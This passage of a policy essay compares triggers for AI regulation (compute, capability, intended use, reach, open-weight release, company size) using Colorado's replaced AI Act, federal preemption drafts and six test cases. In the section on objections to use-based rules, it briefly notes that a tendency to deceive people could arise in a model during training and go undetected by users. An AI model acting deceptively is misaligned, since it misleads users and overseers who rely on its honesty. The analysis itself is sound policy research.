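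Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge suspended enforcement during the case, according to LawFuel. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules as signs of those fears. The EU's delay of its use-based duties may therefore have made it easier for Colorado to weaken similar ones.

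Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law also drops the yearly assessments but still requires companies to keep records and tell people about their use of these tools. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

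Discrimination in hiring is still illegal under older laws. The repealed act would have added a duty to check for it before anyone complained. The new law relies more on people learning that a tool affected them and then using their rights, which many won't do. But by regulating "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence", Colorado may have avoided some of the EU's trouble over whether simple formulas count as AI. A company can't avoid the Colorado law just by showing that its software isn't advanced enough to be AI.

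| Law | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training compute and cost | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, with extra duties based on revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, with a revenue limit | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Use in important decisions | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect |
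| Colorado SB 26-189 | Use in important decisions | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |

As in the EU, a law based on compute came into force while broader rules based on use were delayed or cut back. One reason may be that the capability laws affect a handful of very large companies, while the use-based laws affect every employer, bank and landlord that buys an automated tool.

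### A possible federal override

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but Congress can override them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

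A Senate draft from September 2026 would go further on those dangers by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In some ways, the draft is stronger than SB 1047, which California's governor considered too strict. It would also override state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

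The effect on use-based rules would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the override. A federal law about dangerous models could reasonably replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which deal with the same problem. If it also replaced Colorado's law, a person turned down for a job by an automated tool could lose the right to be told about it, and a federal power to block unsafe models would not restore that right.

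## Which trigger for regulation catches which harm

A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply, such as a training run of more than 10^25 operations or the use of software to rank job applicants. Governments can also act without one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Officials who work this way can respond to a new danger at once, but developers can't prepare for an unstated rule, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

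### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What the regulator observes | When it can first apply | Who bears the duty | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training | Developer | Train more efficiently, or dispute what counts |
| Tested capability | Results on dangerous tasks | Late in training or just after | Developer | Test badly, or not at all |
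| Intended use | The job someone gives the system | When someone designs or buys it for that job | Provider and deployer | Describe the job as less important than it is |
| Reach | Number of users | After release | Developer, or the company offering access | Split users among several versions |
| Manner of release | Whether the developer publishes the weights | Just before publication | Developer | Publish from another country |
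| Size or spending | The company's budget for AI research | Before any model exists | Developer | Split the company, or relabel the spending |

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), suggests asking how early a trigger can be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing limits the duties a law can impose, because a developer who learns after release that a law covers its model can no longer choose the training data more carefully. Outside checks matter because a law may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as the experts say happened with an earlier AI law in New York.

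A company can honestly stay below a compute threshold if the rules don't specify what to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions that a legal definition would have to settle, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether learning after release counts as training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles to make such rules harder to game. The principles also aim to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if the compute used to make a model safer pushes a company over the limit.

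Distillation leaves another gap. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that the European Commission's guidelines treat a smaller model as part of the original if the original's developer distils it. This rule doesn't apply if another company distils the original, although the smaller model may have many of the same dangerous abilities.

A capability trigger gives a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Outside testing reduces this problem, but only if the testers get access early enough. Use-based rules instead give companies a reason to choose their product descriptions carefully. In interviews reported in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), some participants described companies that use distinctions the AI Act doesn't recognise to make their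 products seem less regulated.

### Testing the triggers on six cases

The next table is the author's own analysis, and its results depend on where a law sets each limit. It assumes these triggers:

- **Compute:** more than 10^25 operations.
- **Capability:** a test result that shows serious help with hacking or biological weapons.
- **Use:** a list of important decisions about people, plus a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes.
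- **Reach:** at least ten million monthly users.
- **Release:** any publication of a model's weights.
- **Size:** more than $1 billion a year spent on developing general-purpose AI.

"Caught" means somebody who could prevent most of the harm has a duty in time to do so. "Too late" means the duty begins after much of the harm has happened or become impossible to stop.

| Case | Compute | Capability | Use | Reach | Release | Size |
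|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud score built by a public office | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Police facial recognition from a specialist company | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Small open image model that strangers adapt to make deepfakes | Missed | Missed | Too late | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Near-frontier open-weight model from a company that spends $300 million a year | Caught | Caught | Missed | Too late | Caught | Missed |
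| Closed frontier model with strong safeguards from a very large company | Caught | Caught | Missed | Too late | Missed | Caught |
| Chatbot with 50 million users that runs on a small model from a very large company | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |

Only a trigger based on intended use catches the welfare score and the facial recognition software. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) illustrates how a compute trigger misses such systems with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's model needed very little compute. A trigger based on reach misses the welfare score because only a few officials use it. Counting claimants instead of users wouldn't help much, because a score that affects 100,000 people is still far below a limit of ten million.

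A trigger based on use comes too late for the deepfake model because its developer published it for making ordinary pictures. The harmful purpose appears when somebody adapts a copy, and by then the developer can't withdraw the other copies. A capability test could catch the model if it measured how well a model makes realistic nudes, but so many image models would fail that the test would do little to identify the ones people are likely to abuse.

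Whether a compute threshold catches the near-frontier open model depends on exactly where the threshold is set. If the model's training took 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold would catch it, but California's, at 10^26, would not. The capability trigger works only if testers examine the model before it is published and measure what it can do with its refusals removed.

Three triggers apply to the closed frontier model, and its strong safeguards don't exempt it from any of them. That is reasonable, because the safeguards need checking and anyone who stole the weights could remove them. A use-based rule doesn't cover the model because an intruder doesn't tell the developer how they intend to use it.

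A reach trigger catches the chatbot in time because the harm builds up slowly. If the chatbot gives bad health advice to a small share of its users every month, most of that harm is still to come when its monthly user count passes ten million. The trigger would work poorly for a sudden change in a product people already use. Grok's image feature produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, so the next monthly count would have come after them. The last cell in the row also depends on the company, since a start-up's companion app could have just as many users and escape the size trigger.

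A trigger only decides who has a duty. Orlando's police had a sensible rule about facial recognition and still made a wrongful arrest.

### Combining triggers

No trigger in the table catches more than two of the six cases, so a law would need at least three triggers to catch them all. The only three that would are use, release and size. Compute and capability are still useful. A size trigger identifies a company but not which of its models are dangerous, and tests are still the best way to find that out.

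The California experts also recommend choosing a trigger that fits the purpose of the law. They divide triggers into properties of the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself, and its impact. To spare start-ups, a law could exempt companies with few employees. To prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, it could rely on tests for that ability, much as US law relies on tests for lead in children's products. To deal with large-scale disruption, it could apply based on how many people or businesses depend on a model, and whether they use it for decisions about jobs, housing or benefits.

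They accept compute as an easy first filter but advise against using it alone. They also want regulators to be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold, because adjusting a compute threshold wouldn't help if compute stopped predicting capability.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, praise the working group's draft for recognising that different policies need different criteria. For example, rules against discrimination concern different systems and companies from rules about frontier models. This fits Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh's proposal to define a harm first and then decide which companies must deal with it.

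van der Geest would combine compute with capability tests and assessments of real-world effects, and would judge each model against the best ones at the time. A moving limit wouldn't go out of date as a fixed one does. But a model that can help with a biological attack doesn't become harmless because a better one appears, so a purely relative limit would release it from scrutiny too early.

An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. But the bill's strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on compute. The experts had advised against ordinary measures of company size, because small companies can build powerful models and large ones may only be experimenting with AI. Requiring high revenue as well as high compute keeps burdens off small developers, but it also exempts a start-up with little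 revenue and a very dangerous model from those duties.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules about frontier AI should apply mainly to companies, and suggest a trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The trigger counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so it would exempt a supermarket chain with a large turnover and a small AI team. This avoids one of the California experts' objections.

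They argue mainly that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, and a foreign government might steal it and use it to build its own powerful models. The company might also hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its safety committee. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as when one can carry out long tasks unaided and a weaker one can provide instructions for making a pathogen. A rule that applies to models one at a time could miss all of these dangers.

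A company-based rule also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers change their models constantly, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and to report major decisions in between.

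They compare AI with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted AI model is more like the account, because its safety depends on monitoring and security that the company has to keep up. This comparison doesn't work for downloaded models, which the developer no longer controls.

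A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

The more serious problem is that dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies. If efficiency gains cut the cost of matching a given model to a sixth each year, and the same held for a whole research budget, matching the results of a $1 billion programme would cost about $170 million after one year and $28 million after two. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to serious risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on who may possess a model could threaten personal liberty. They also leave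 out facial recognition and other single-task systems, so their proposal isn't meant to cover the first two rows of the table.

Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the US executive branch is considering a version of this approach, in which an industry body supervised by a government agency would set binding rules for every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would control the body.

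### Grading the release of open weights

A rule that treated every open release alike would be either too weak for the most capable models or far too strict for the rest. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 models for generating text. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose matching the form of release to the evidence about a model's safety:

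| Evidence about the model | Form of release |
|---|---|
| Low risk, as for most models | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a safety threshold, but clearly useful to science | Only approved researchers can download them |
| Too risky to hand over, but still useful for research | Researchers can run experiments in a controlled environment, without getting the weights |
| Too dangerous for any of these | Perhaps no open release |

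The UK Biobank, a large store of health data for medical research, already gives access only to researchers it has approved and requires them to keep the data secure. Özcan and colleagues prefer such controls to licence terms, which are hard to enforce once anyone can download a model. For example, Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

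The plan depends on capability tests to identify which models are above the threshold, and on other developers holding back similar models. Özcan and colleagues therefore want government safety institutes to agree on common tests and thresholds, but no country has to adopt them.

Graded release would also change a result in the table. The proposal is aimed at advanced general-purpose models and dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, so the small image model that strangers adapt to make deepfakes would probably fall into the first group. An open-release rule would then miss it. Covering it would require a separate duty for image models, such as removing sexual images from the training data before publication.

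### Objections to use-based rules

Use-based rules do best on the welfare score and facial recognition, but they have serious weaknesses of their own.

**Nobody can list every use in advance.** A general-purpose model may create kinds of work that don't exist yet. Lawmakers can respond with very broad wording, but that can cover ordinary business activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Under its definition of a decision, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

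This justifies careful drafting, but it is a weak reason to have no list. Governments were deciding who gets benefits, and employers were deciding whom to hire, long before AI, so a list of such decisions doesn't have to predict what future models will be able to do. It will miss some new uses, but lawmakers can add them later.

**Deployers don't understand the model.** A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can't see how the developer trained the model inside it, and the developer doesn't know how the hospital will use it. The forklift maker Jungheinrich called this "a chicken-and-egg problem" in an interview for Hacker, Kilian and Costas.

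The usual answer is to require companies to share information with each other. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models normally have to explain their models' abilities and limits to companies that build on those models. Suppliers of other components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. Deployers of these systems must report serious incidents to the provider.

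Meyers and colleagues find gaps in this chain. If a bank discovers that its lending software rejects applicants because of a flaw in the underlying language model, it must tell the company that sold the software. But the AI Act doesn't require that company to tell the model's developer, or the developer to warn other banks whose software uses the same model. The Act's documentation exemption for most open-source models widens these gaps.

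Meyers and colleagues propose requiring everyone in the chain to share whatever the others need to prevent and correct harm, with protection for trade secrets. The think tank that published their study lists Amazon and Microsoft among its supporters, and spreading duties along the chain could suit large developers. The bank example is still a good argument for the proposal, but sharing information won't help if the developer doesn't know why its model behaves as it does.

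**Compliance costs fall hardest on small organisations.** A €200,000 compliance programme takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns €2 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns €1 billion. The head of a health technology company told Hacker, Kilian and Costas that a start-up may have to hire a regulatory officer on its first day. A small town's welfare office has the same difficulty and can't pass the cost on to customers.

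These accounts come from 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025, and the German AI Association supported the study. They show what companies expected to be difficult, but don't measure what compliance costs. Civil society groups in the same study defended the AI Act and warned against weakening it.

Participants suggested templates, short practical guides, a single office to contact, and supervised trials in which companies can learn the rules before they face fines. One proposed two years of lenient enforcement for small companies. Another objected that a formal pause would also protect companies that broke the law deliberately. Exempting small organisations would be a worse solution, because losing a payment by mistake harms a family as much in a small town as in a large city. Several towns that use the same software could share one assessment of it, and each could add the facts about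 its own claimants.

**Use-based rules come too late for some very large harms**, such as an epidemic caused by the first serious misuse of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive people would arise during training, and that a model's users could rarely detect it. Giving deployers better information doesn't solve these problems, because the duty has to fall on the developer before release. This is the best argument for keeping a capability or company trigger alongside use-based rules.

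### The cost of adding triggers

If each trigger misses something, a government might want to adopt all six. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and two independent triggers each catch 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. The regulator has 1,000 working days to examine the models the law covers.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Days for each model |
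|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 40 | 95 | 7.4 |
| Both triggers needed | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| Either trigger enough | 48 | 181 | 4.4 |

Regulating models that meet either trigger, rather than using one trigger alone, covers eight additional dangerous models but also 86 additional harmless ones, and cuts the time the regulator can spend on each model by about 40%. If a proper examination takes a week, the regulator might identify fewer of the dangerous models even though it covers more of them.

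Several triggers can also put the same company under overlapping duties. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of one set of checks under the AI Act repeated what German banking rules already required. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under several EU laws. Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California and the EU's Code of Practice set them according to severity, while New York's RAISE Act has a single deadline. The overlaps could multiply, since US state legislatures introduced about 370 AI-related measures in 2026, according to Koonin (2026).

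Rules that nobody enforces can put the companies that obey them at a disadvantage. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology company, told Hacker, Kilian and Costas that firms preparing for the AI Act were losing out to competitors who ignored it, because many of the national authorities meant to enforce it didn't exist yet.

Governments can reduce this extra work without giving up the wider coverage. One incident report could go to every authority that needs it, and a bank could use its existing risk checks to meet the AI Act's requirements where the two match. A regulator can also examine models in stages. In the example where either trigger is enough, it could first spend one day on each of the 229 models. If this check cleared 90% of the harmless models and none of the dangerous ones, the regulator would have nearly 12 days for each of the 66 models left.
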